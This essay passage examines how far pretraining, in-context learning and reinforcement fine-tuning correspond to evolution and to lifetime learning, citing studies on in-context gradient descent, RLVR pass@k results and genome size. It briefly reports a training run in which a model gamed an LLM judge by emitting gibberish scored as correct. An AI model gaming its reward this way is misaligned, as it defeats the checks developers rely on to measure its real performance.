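The transformer needed only 20 to 40 pairs to learn a new linear function, but the outer loop had used about 1.3 billion pairs to train it. By the usual 6 × N × D rule, that training took around 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about one two-millionth of the compute used for GPT-3. The slow, wasteful outer loop produced a fast, efficient way of learning, which is the pattern Patel sees in evolution. The outer loop did not always succeed. With lists of 50 numbers, the loss hardly changed in 500,000 training steps unless the researchers began with easier functions.

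### Whether the inner learner uses gradient descent

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) provides good evidence that, for simple regression, a network can run the kind of small internal gradient descent that Karpathy had in mind.

Their argument starts with a learner that fits y = Wx to N example pairs, beginning with W = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives

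W = (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ,

so the learner's prediction for a new input x is

Wx = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

In other words, it compares the new input with each earlier input, multiplies each earlier answer by the similarity, and adds up the results. A transformer's attention layers compute a similar sum. They score each earlier token against the current one and add up the tokens' contributions in proportion to the scores. With suitable weights, the two sums are identical if the layer uses "linear" attention, which omits the softmax, a step in ordinary transformers that turns the scores into positive fractions adding up to one.

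To test whether training would find such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. The layer also failed on unusually large inputs in the same way as gradient descent. Networks with two or five layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent, but a slightly improved version of gradient descent matched them. The researchers expected these findings to explain only a limited part of what happens in large models.

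Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that the result applies to language models. The regression network trains only on sequences of example pairs, whereas a language model trains on text that rarely has this form. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, the hand-made solution would also set more than 99.99 percent of the entries in some weight matrices to zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. Finally, gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, but shuffling eight examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt changes its predictions. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis."

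Other researchers have similar doubts. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out that transformers used in practice do use the softmax, and that the regression results assume a particular way of packing inputs and answers into tokens. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) questions whether plain attention suits in-context learning on general tasks.

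The shuffling experiment is good evidence that in-context learning in language models does not exactly match batch gradient descent, but it does not show what the models do instead. For the comparison with a lifetime, the number of learning steps probably matters more than their exact form. If each layer does about one step, a network with 80 layers does about 80 steps each time it processes a token, while a training run may update the weights a million times.

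### What the training data has to be like

Training a network on prediction doesn't always make it learn in context. The network can often lower its loss by memorizing instead, and the training data determines which it does.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) studied this with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight images with their labels and then a ninth image to label. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could do well by memorizing the labels. The test used characters the network had never seen, arbitrarily labeled 0 or 1, so the network could learn their labels only from the examples in the context.

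Networks learned from context when the same character appeared several times in a sequence and when there were many different characters, each of them rare. Letting a character's label change from one sequence to the next also helped. Human text has all these properties. A surname may appear forty times in one article and in hardly any others, and many words change meaning with the subject. The network's design also mattered, since older recurrent networks with the same number of weights didn't learn from context on the same data.

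In most of these experiments, the better a network learned from context, the less it memorized. Some networks used the context at first but stopped as they memorized more labels. The networks kept both abilities when the frequencies of the characters followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Words in many languages roughly follow this pattern. When all characters were equally common, the networks learned from context and memorized almost nothing. These networks are a small-scale version of the "cognitive core" that Karpathy would like to separate from a model's knowledge, though telling characters apart requires far less background knowledge than most tasks people give a language model.

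In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many tasks a network must see before it can learn new ones. They again used linear regression, now with eight inputs and some noise, and trained networks on a fixed collection of functions. They compared each network with two ideal predictors. One considers only the functions in the training collection and infers which of them produced the data. The other, ridge regression, allows for any linear function.

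With up to about 64 functions, the network behaved like the predictor that only recognizes old functions, doing very well on those and badly on new ones. As the collection grew, it came closer to ridge regression, with a clear turning point between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Training on more examples of the same functions made the network worse at new ones below that point but better above it, where it could still have lowered its training loss further by specializing in the old functions.

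The turning point rose only moderately with the difficulty of the problem. It was about 2¹⁵ functions for 16 inputs and 2¹⁶ for 32. The range of possible functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the network needs to see only a tiny, shrinking share of them. Raventós and colleagues are cautious about applying this result to language, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text.

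Amodei's experience with GPT-2 suggests that something similar to learning within a lifetime happens in context. He told Patel that when he gave the model a list of house prices and floor areas, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing linear regression. It didn't do this very well, but he says it had never seen that exact problem before.

### How much a model stores from each token

Patel and Karpathy also discussed why learning in context feels more like real intelligence than pretraining does, if both may run on something like gradient descent. Patel suggested that the difference might lie in how much a model stores from each token. His example was the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, this gives

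(7 × 10¹⁰ weights × 16 bits) / (1.5 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

When the model reads a prompt, it keeps a working memory called the key-value cache, which holds the results that later tokens will need for attention. Patel put its growth at 320 kilobytes per token. The model's design confirms this. Each of its 80 layers saves 8 pairs of vectors, each vector has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

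80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 2.6 million bits.

Dividing 2.6 million by 0.075 gives 35 million, so Patel's ratio is right.

The ratio of 35 million compares storage space, however, not knowledge gained. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so learning which token comes next can provide at most 17 bits of information. The model computes everything in the cache from its weights and the tokens it has read, so the rest of the 2.6 million bits must be derived from information it already had. Comparing the most information a token can add to the context with the most the weights can store per training token lowers the ratio to about 230.

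The figures help explain why a model handles material in its prompt so much better than material it met in training. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the cache to working memory. He says a model asked about a book will give a roughly correct answer, and a much better one if the chapter is in its prompt. But a model can have ready access to a text without learning from it, and Patel's ratio doesn't measure whether the model has built anything new out of what it read.

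### Learning over long contexts

The context limit grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. In 2026, Amodei spoke of a million tokens, which he estimated would take a person days or weeks to read. At the human reading speed Cotra uses, a million words would take about 80 hours, or two working weeks. Her figure for a human lifetime is more than three thousand times as long.

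Amodei described in-context learning to Patel as similar to human learning on the job, but somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. He thought that it and the broad knowledge from training might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center." His best example was programming, where a new engineer might take six months to learn a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context and start work.

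Patel replied that programmers are unusual because so much of what they need to know is already written down. His own video editors spend months working out what he and his audience like. He has built language-model tools for similar tasks, such as picking good clips from a transcript. They do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he has found no way to help them improve as he would a new employee.

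They also disagreed about whether longer contexts would close this gap. Patel said people find that models get worse at using very long contexts, and he asked why anyone should expect 10 or 100 million tokens to replace six months of experience. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He said models may do badly when developers train them on short contexts and then offer customers long ones, and that long contexts also need a lot of memory. With Llama 3's design, the cache for a million tokens would take up about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the weights. A hundred million tokens would need about 33 terabytes, though newer designs can use less memory.

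Neither of them offered a measurement. Amodei runs a company that sells these models, and his account relied mostly on what its engineers report. He did not claim that context alone was enough. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

### Byrnes on frozen imitators

Byrnes, whose earlier essay argued against comparing training with evolution, made a different argument in 2026: people who discuss continual learning often have too small a problem in mind. They worry that a model will lose track of information, so they suggest longer contexts or better notes. Byrnes is thinking of the kind of learning done by AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, which began with random weights and became an expert by playing millions of games against itself. It learned new ways of seeing the board, each building on the last, without being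 shown them. He thinks human learning is like this. In his view, notes could not give a 15-year-old the expertise that a 35-year-old has built over 20 years, just as a prompt could not turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

Byrnes imagines sealing Amodei's "country of geniuses" off from the outside world for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in. If the geniuses were people, they would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy in that time. Byrnes asks whether language models with fixed weights could do the same. Later generations of the models would have to work in fields that appear nowhere in their training data, with everything known about those fields held in the context. He is sure that a model given a huge textbook on one such field could not understand the subject well enough to criticize it and add to it, but he allows that future models might match what the human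 geniuses could do in a minute.

He supports this with an argument about imitation. Suppose a transformer watches a deep Q-network, an early kind of game-playing program, learn the Atari game Breakout over a million weight updates. The transformer trains on predicting the program's next move, and then its developers freeze its weights and let it play. To keep imitating the program, the transformer would have to improve as the program did. But the program improved by changing its weights, and the transformer can now change only its temporary activity.

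An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, find the one that was really learning, and run it. A real transformer is limited to the closest approximation it can compute in a pass through its layers. Byrnes cites von Oswald and colleagues as showing that a prompt can substitute for a small number of weight updates. He thinks the only practical way to get the effect of millions of updates is to carry them out, and then the system is no longer just imitating. By the same reasoning, a language model may be good at imitating a man named Joe, both as he is today and after a month of studying category theory, but it can't imitate the month of study in a way that would extend to years of work in an entirely new field.

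The argument about imitation is stronger than the one about the textbook. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and there is no reason to expect them to contain a copy of some other large learning system. Whether a model could master a new science from its prompt is an empirical question, and Byrnes gives only his opinion on it. A fair test might give a model that had never seen chess the rules and several thousand games in its prompt, then have it play against strong humans. Models can also write out their reasoning and build on it, which lets them take many more steps than they have layers. Byrnes says this makes no difference, but he doesn't argue the point in detail.

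### Replies to the argument

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) predates Byrnes's argument but is the closest thing to a direct test of his example. Laskin, Wang and colleagues recorded reinforcement-learning programs as they progressed from clumsy to expert play. They then trained a transformer to predict each next action from the actions and rewards before it, and froze its weights. Because the recorded programs kept improving, the transformer could predict their actions well only by inferring what a slightly better player would do next.

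In one set of tasks, an agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a room of 9 by 9 squares. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements appeared in training. When tested on a mostly unfamiliar set of rooms, the frozen transformer explored, used what it found, and ended up close to the best possible score. It improved after fewer attempts than the programs it had imitated, though they did slightly better in the end. A similar transformer that had seen only expert play mostly failed to improve.

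This disproves any claim that a frozen imitator can't improve through trial and error. But the transformer had far less left to learn than the Breakout program in Byrnes's example, which had to learn everything about its game. The transformer had already learned in training how such rooms work, and only the locations of the key and door were new. There are 6,561 possible arrangements, so identifying the right one takes less than 13 bits of information. Laskin and colleagues also found that the context had to cover two to four whole attempts. Their attempts lasted at most 50 steps, and they name longer attempts as the main obstacle to using the method elsewhere. Byrnes himself is reluctant to take the result at face value.

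The failure of the transformer that saw only experts also matters for language models, because most published writing resembles expert play. It presents finished work and leaves out the mistakes that led to it. Some text records people learning, such as forum threads in which someone gradually fixes a program. If the result carries over to text, a model may learn less about how to improve from a polished textbook than from an argument that goes wrong several times before it succeeds.

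Another reply is that a model doesn't have to keep everything in its context, because it can write what it learns into a database and look it up later, with no change to its weights. One critic of Byrnes asks why a system that had filled a database with a thousand textbooks that no one has written yet shouldn't count as having learned. Such a system would have gained knowledge in some sense, and human science also depends on written records. But reading those records changes people, so that they can understand things they couldn't before. A model with fixed weights reads the thousandth textbook with the same abilities it had when it read the first, apart from whatever it can put back into its context. The database is therefore only as useful as the model's ability to learn a new subject by reading about it, which Byrnes doubts.

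Developers could instead move what a model learns in context into its weights. The model might turn its notes into training examples, and developers could then train it on them with ordinary gradient descent. Doing this repeatedly is difficult because networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, and starting again from random weights each time would take a great deal of computation. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented a faster method, Doc-to-LoRA. It uses a second network, trained to estimate how training on a document would change the model's weights, to produce a small set of changes immediately.

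Byrnes doesn't think Doc-to-LoRA amounts to continual learning in his sense, since adding a document to the weights is much less than building up a new field. He leaves open whether some other method of updating weights might work. If one did, it would not contradict him, because the system would then be learning through changes to its weights and not by imitation alone. But in-context learning alone would no longer be the counterpart of a lifetime in the comparison with biology. The context would hold what a model had learned recently, and the weights, which Patel's version of the comparison assigns to evolution, would keep changing throughout the model's working life.

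## Reinforcement learning as the counterpart of a lifetime

Reinforcement fine-tuning is the other obvious candidate for the counterpart of a lifetime, and Karpathy loosely makes this comparison. Like a person's years of practice, it works by trial and error and has lasting effects, whereas in-context learning does not change a model's weights. Whether the comparison holds depends on what a model can learn from its own attempts and how much it must know before the first one.

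### One training step

When a computer can check the answers, researchers call reinforcement fine-tuning "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards," or RLVR. A popular algorithm for it is GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

The model receives a problem and generates a group of rollouts, often 8 or 16. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A checking program gives each rollout a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates each rollout's "advantage," or how much better it did than the rest of the group:

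A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of each rollout's tokens in proportion to its advantage. The updated model then generates new rollouts for the next batch of problems.

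All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage. If the model follows several false leads before it reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the false leads too. Karpathy described this to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw." Over many rollouts, useful steps should still be reinforced more than false leads, because they appear more often in successful attempts, but the noise makes learning slow.

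### Why the model needs a head start

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average to get its first success. At p = 0.1, that is ten attempts, and a group of eight rollouts will contain at least one success 57 percent of the time, so training can start right away.

At p = 10⁻¹², the model needs a trillion attempts on average to solve a problem once. If each attempt is only 1,000 tokens long, the model will generate 10¹⁵ tokens, nearly 70 times as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3, before it gets its first reward. Until then it learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) points out that when every rollout in a group fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the group gives no signal for updating the weights.

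Probabilities this small arise easily. A network with random weights and GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has less than one chance in 100 trillion of producing a particular three-token answer. If a web task needs six correct clicks in a row, and a random click has one chance in a hundred of being right, random clicking completes the task with probability 10⁻¹².

Karpathy's web agent at OpenAI, part of a project called Universe, faced similar odds. Many researchers at the time were training agents on games, where agents often earn their first rewards by chance. In Breakout, for example, random joystick movements sometimes hit the ball. Karpathy doubted that games would lead to AGI and wanted an agent that could do something like an accountant's work. He told Patel that the project came far too early, before there was a language model to build on. If pretraining raises the chance of getting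 each click right in the six-click task to one in two, the success rate rises to 1 in 64, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce.

Reinforcement learning can start from random weights when the task itself keeps p high. AlphaZero, for example, played against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was, and it won a fair share of games even when it played very badly. Few useful tasks have an opponent that improves in step with the learner, and none is known for a task such as filling in a tax return.

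Other kinds of post-training also seem to depend on a capable pretrained model. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning can't easily add missing retrieval and reasoning skills. It works only if it lasts about as long as pretraining did, which makes it, in effect, more pretraining. The paper recommends mixing reasoning examples into the pretraining text early on.

### How much a model can learn from each attempt

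Pretraining avoids the 1/p problem because it shows the model the right token whether or not the model would have found it. Patel puts numbers on the difference in his essay *bits per sample*. A bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. If the model gives the right answer a probability p, seeing that answer provides −log₂ p bits. A pass-or-fail score on the model's own guess provides, on average, at most

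−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which never exceeds 1.

| Chance of success, p | Average attempts before a success | Bits from seeing the answer | Most bits from a pass-or-fail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹² | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

When the success rate p is above 0.5, the pass-or-fail score provides more information than the answer does. But Patel notes that a model has to improve its success rate tenfold many times to reach that level, and that each tenfold improvement takes roughly the same amount of computing. Most of the training therefore happens at success rates where pass-or-fail scores provide almost no information.

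These figures treat the answer as a single token, but a real rollout may run to thousands of tokens and receive only one score. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gains at most about 3 bits per token through most of pretraining. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, which he considers typical of early reasoning models, reinforcement learning provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guesses that a rollout needs about a million tokens, which would make the gap with pretraining more than a millionfold.

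An experiment in *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines, 2025) fits this argument. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and adding to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, which hold far fewer numbers. In its smallest form, it adjusts a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which has 17 million entries, using only 8,192 numbers. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model could absorb at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA had about 3 million adjustable numbers, which should have been ample, and it did as well as training all 8 billion weights.

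DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model made 5.3 million attempts, so by the same count it received at most 5.3 million bits from its rewards, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

These are upper limits on information, which is only loosely related to skill. Ord points out that much of what a model learns from the internet is of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while information about whether it succeeded at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Developers can also give partial credit, which raises the limit somewhat. AlphaZero became an expert at Go with only the rules and the results of its games as outside information, and worked out the rest by computation. The small number of bits does suggest that a pretrained model already contains most of what it needs to solve the problems,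 but whether it does has long been disputed.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers usually test whether reinforcement fine-tuning adds abilities by comparing a model's pass@k before and after training. Pass@k is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with success rate p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose the original ("base") model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 16 percent, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first success rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 percent and pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

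Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across math, programming and visual problems. Their math tests used Llama 3.1 8B and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a hard high-school math contest, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

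With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They also checked whether the trained models did worse only because their answers had become less varied. Making the outputs more random helped a little but did not close the gap. A further test found that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions itself, but the test used only two problems, so it is weaker evidence.

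A model trained on the written solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did beat its base model at every k. This method, called distillation, is a form of imitation learning. In these experiments, imitation, unlike reinforcement, gave the model new ways of solving problems.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept the pattern but interpret it differently in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its pass@256 is already practically 100 percent. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Most updates in standard training are on such problems, so a falling average may hide real gains on others.

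They looked for those gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The zero-advantage problem didn't arise because they scored failures as −1 and didn't subtract the group average. The update therefore made the failed attempts less likely, which left more probability for approaches the model hadn't tried. They then built a method, BBG, that gives most of the weight to problems the model rarely or never solves.

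Bangera and Gupta (2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*) followed a much smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 stages of training on grade-school math. Its pass@256 went up, but they conclude that training only made the model use its best reasoning more often, since the base model could already solve nearly everything in 256 attempts. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and the classifiers worked about equally well at every stage.

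| Study and training method | Model and test | pass@1, percent | pass@256, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 64.5 → 77.5 | 96.2 → 93.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 7.4 → 10.8 | 53.3 → 46.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, BBG | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 7.4 → 9.9 | 53.3 → 63.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, BBG | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MinervaMath | 24.4 → 37.1 | 80.9 → 81.1 |
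| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 58.0 → 61.3 | 94.5 → 96.9 |

The largest gain at 256 attempts was ten percentage points on AIME 2025, which is only three more problems because the test has 30. On the other tests, BBG roughly preserved what the base model could do. "Unsolvable" is a loose term here, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 77 percent of the time.

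Cai and colleagues report a bigger improvement for five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while a mixed method raised it by 9.8 points. The mixed method finds problems near the limit of the model's ability, trains the model on a teacher's solutions to about twenty of them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Training on a teacher's solutions is imitation learning, so the result supports combining the two more than it shows that reinforcement learning works alone. Cai and colleagues also mention more optimistic work on longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning. ProRL (2025), which takes this approach, found that it can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

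Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so in a trivial sense the base model can already produce any solution. Yue and colleagues recognize this and count only solutions that appear within a practical number of attempts. The useful question is how far reinforcement learning can raise p, the probability of a correct solution. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 makes an existing ability reliable, while raising it from 10⁻¹² to 0.9 would create a new ability by any ordinary standard. Reinforcement learning can't make the second change directly, because in practice the model would never produce a correct solution to reward.

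Reinforcement learning might teach a model new tasks indirectly, by improving skills it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) observes that the chance of completing a long chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length, and argues that practice on solvable problems makes each step more reliable until the model can complete long chains. In the six-click example, an agent could practice one- and two-click tasks until it got each click right 90 percent of the time. It would then complete the full task 53 percent of the time, despite never having earned a reward on it.

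This account fits most of the evidence and agrees with the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behavior on tasks near the limit of its ability. However, all of these experiments used fairly small models, and some trained them only briefly. Chen and colleagues trained for 140 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to what the largest companies' training runs can add.

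### How far it resembles a lifetime

People also become more reliable with practice and master long tasks by first mastering the parts, but they need far fewer attempts. Chen and colleagues went through their training problems 20 times, with eight rollouts per problem each time, for a total of 160 attempts per problem. In his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes of hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task, whereas a student might practice a textbook problem once or twice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training involved 5.3 million attempts, which would take a person about a century without sleep at ten minutes each.

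People also learn from more than the final result. Patel gave Karpathy the example of an entrepreneur who works on a company for ten years before finding out whether it has succeeded, and who learns a great deal in that time, very little of it from the outcome. Karpathy agreed that people review what went well and what didn't, and said that language models had no equivalent. He thinks people use reinforcement learning mainly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball at a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. If he is right, training a model only on final scores leaves out most of how people learn over a lifetime.

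The model also lacks a person's single, continuous stream of experience. A person who fails at something in the morning can remember the failure when trying again in the afternoon. In each training step, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. All 512 rollouts used the same weights, and each began with an empty context, so no attempt could draw on the memory of another. They affected the next step only through one small change to the weights, which all the rollouts in that step shared.

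In some ways, reinforcement learning looks more like natural selection than like learning within a lifetime. Many variants try something, each gets a crude score at the end, and whatever the successful ones did becomes more common. But natural selection depends on useful mutations arising by chance, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight. Still, the feedback is much closer to an animal's success or failure in reproducing than to a student's thoughts about an exam.

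A model's behavior within a rollout, such as noticing a mistake and changing its approach, is more like human learning. When such behavior leads to the right answer, the update makes it more likely to recur. Thinking Machines saw models learn to backtrack and check their own work in its reinforcement-learning experiments. Reinforcement fine-tuning can therefore act as another outer loop that improves in-context learning.

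The rewards also come from outside. Engineers decide which problems count and write the tests. Where no simple test exists, they may have another language model judge the work. Karpathy told Patel about a training run in which this went wrong. The model appeared to have become perfect at math, but its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh," which the judge scored as certainly correct. He thinks such a judge may work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for hundreds. Children also try to please teachers and pass tests, but they have many other sources of feedback, such as whether something they built stays up.

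### Why companies build so many training environments

Companies spend a great deal on reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring. Patel pressed Amodei on this spending, arguing that if pretraining's inefficiency is excusable because it produces a quick learner, as evolution did, that learner shouldn't need these environments.

Amodei answered by pointing to breadth, which he credits for GPT-2's ability to generalize. He said Anthropic doesn't aim to use environments to teach every skill, just as it doesn't try to show a model every possible sentence in pretraining. He told Patel, as evidence that reinforcement learning is following the same course as pretraining, that performance rises steadily with the logarithm of training time on math contests and a wide range of other tasks. He also said Anthropic already sees substantial generalization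 from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He was less sure about work that is very hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

Amodei gave no figures for the second claim, which matters more because steady improvement on the tasks in training doesn't show that a model is getting better at others. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, complains that Amodei returns to the GPT-2 analogy in every reply. He thinks that if reinforcement learning generalized well, the companies would have demonstrated it by now. As evidence that it doesn't, he cites Mechanize, a supplier that says an engineer spends about a week building an environment around a single failure observed in a leading model.

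Patel's later essay describes a similar effort by human experts. Data companies advertise for specialists who can turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic merger documents. He estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, scoring rules and explanations of their thinking.

Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning will generalize less than Amodei expects. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, from Ming dynasty politics to fashion advice, so a higher score on one subject was a sign of improvement in many others. Reinforcement learning covers subjects that developers pick, and it provides far less information about each. DeepMind had hoped that an agent trained on one Atari game would learn the next one faster, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. Those agents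 lacked a language model's broad knowledge, so the result may not apply to language models.

The small regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues give Amodei's position some support, because networks went from recognizing old tasks to learning new ones once their training was varied enough. Nobody knows whether there is a similar threshold for office work, or where it would be. A direct test would be to train models on increasing numbers of environments and measure their progress on kinds of work that none of the environments covered.

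The outcome would also affect the biological comparison. If broad reinforcement training produces a better general learner, it continues the work of the outer loop, as Amodei suggests. If it adds one skill at a time, it is closer to vocational training, which does happen within a lifetime.

The number of environments doesn't show which of these possibilities is right, because companies would have a reason to build them even if their models were excellent learners. Each new employee has to learn Excel separately, but a developer can train the skill into a model's weights once and, as Patel notes, spread the cost over billions of sessions. Without that training, even a model that could master Excel from a manual in its prompt would have to reread the manual in every new conversation.

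## What a genome passes on and what trained weights pass on

A developer who has trained a skill into a model's weights can pass it on exactly by copying the weights. Animals can't do this, because an adult's brain connections are lost when it dies and its offspring start from a genome, which is much smaller than a brain's wiring or a large model's weights. Patel concludes from this size difference that genomes and pretrained weights must pass on different things. If he is right, the comparison between evolution and pretraining is weaker than it looks.

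### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, which comes to 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. Cotra uses this size in her genome anchor. Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which is one byte per base pair. The correct figure is a quarter of that, which strengthens his argument.

*Lost in translation* compares the genome's 750 megabytes to the contents of an old compact disc and notes that even this figure implausibly assumes that every base pair matters to the brain. Only 1 to 2 percent of the genome, or about 7.5 to 15 megabytes, codes for proteins. Other stretches control when and where cells make those proteins, which also affects how a brain grows, so it is hard to say how much of the genome concerns the brain.

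Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates how much space a full list of the brain's connections would take. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so it takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits to identify the neuron at the far end of a connection. For 10¹⁴ connections, the list needs

10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. It would be longer still if it recorded how strong each connection is.

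| What is stored | Size | Multiple of the human genome |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, one bit for each pair of neurons | 11 kilobytes | 0.000015 |
| Genome of *C. elegans* | 25 megabytes | 0.03 |
| Human genome | 750 megabytes | 1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights at 16 bits | 140 gigabytes | 190 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights at 16 bits | 350 gigabytes | 470 |
| A model with 5 trillion weights at 16 bits (Patel's rough size for leading models) | 10 terabytes | 13,000 |
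| One bit for each human synapse | 12.5 terabytes | 17,000 |
| Zador's list of human brain connections | 460 terabytes | 600,000 |

The worm is an exception because its genome, unlike a human's, could store a finished network connection by connection. The worm has only 302 neurons, and its genome could hold the complete wiring more than 2,000 times over. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

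Zador notes that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. He suggests that a small genome may be useful because it favors general wiring rules over details that matter in only one situation. But the lungfish is weak evidence for this, because a human genome 40 times larger would still be about 15,000 times too small to list the brain's connections.

### The objection from size

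Patel develops his objection in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he suggests that evolution found good hyperparameters and loss functions rather than trained parameters. Hyperparameters are settings engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers and the size of each weight update, and loss functions are measures of error. He thinks the equivalent of training the weights happens during an animal's life, and the results are stored in its synapses.

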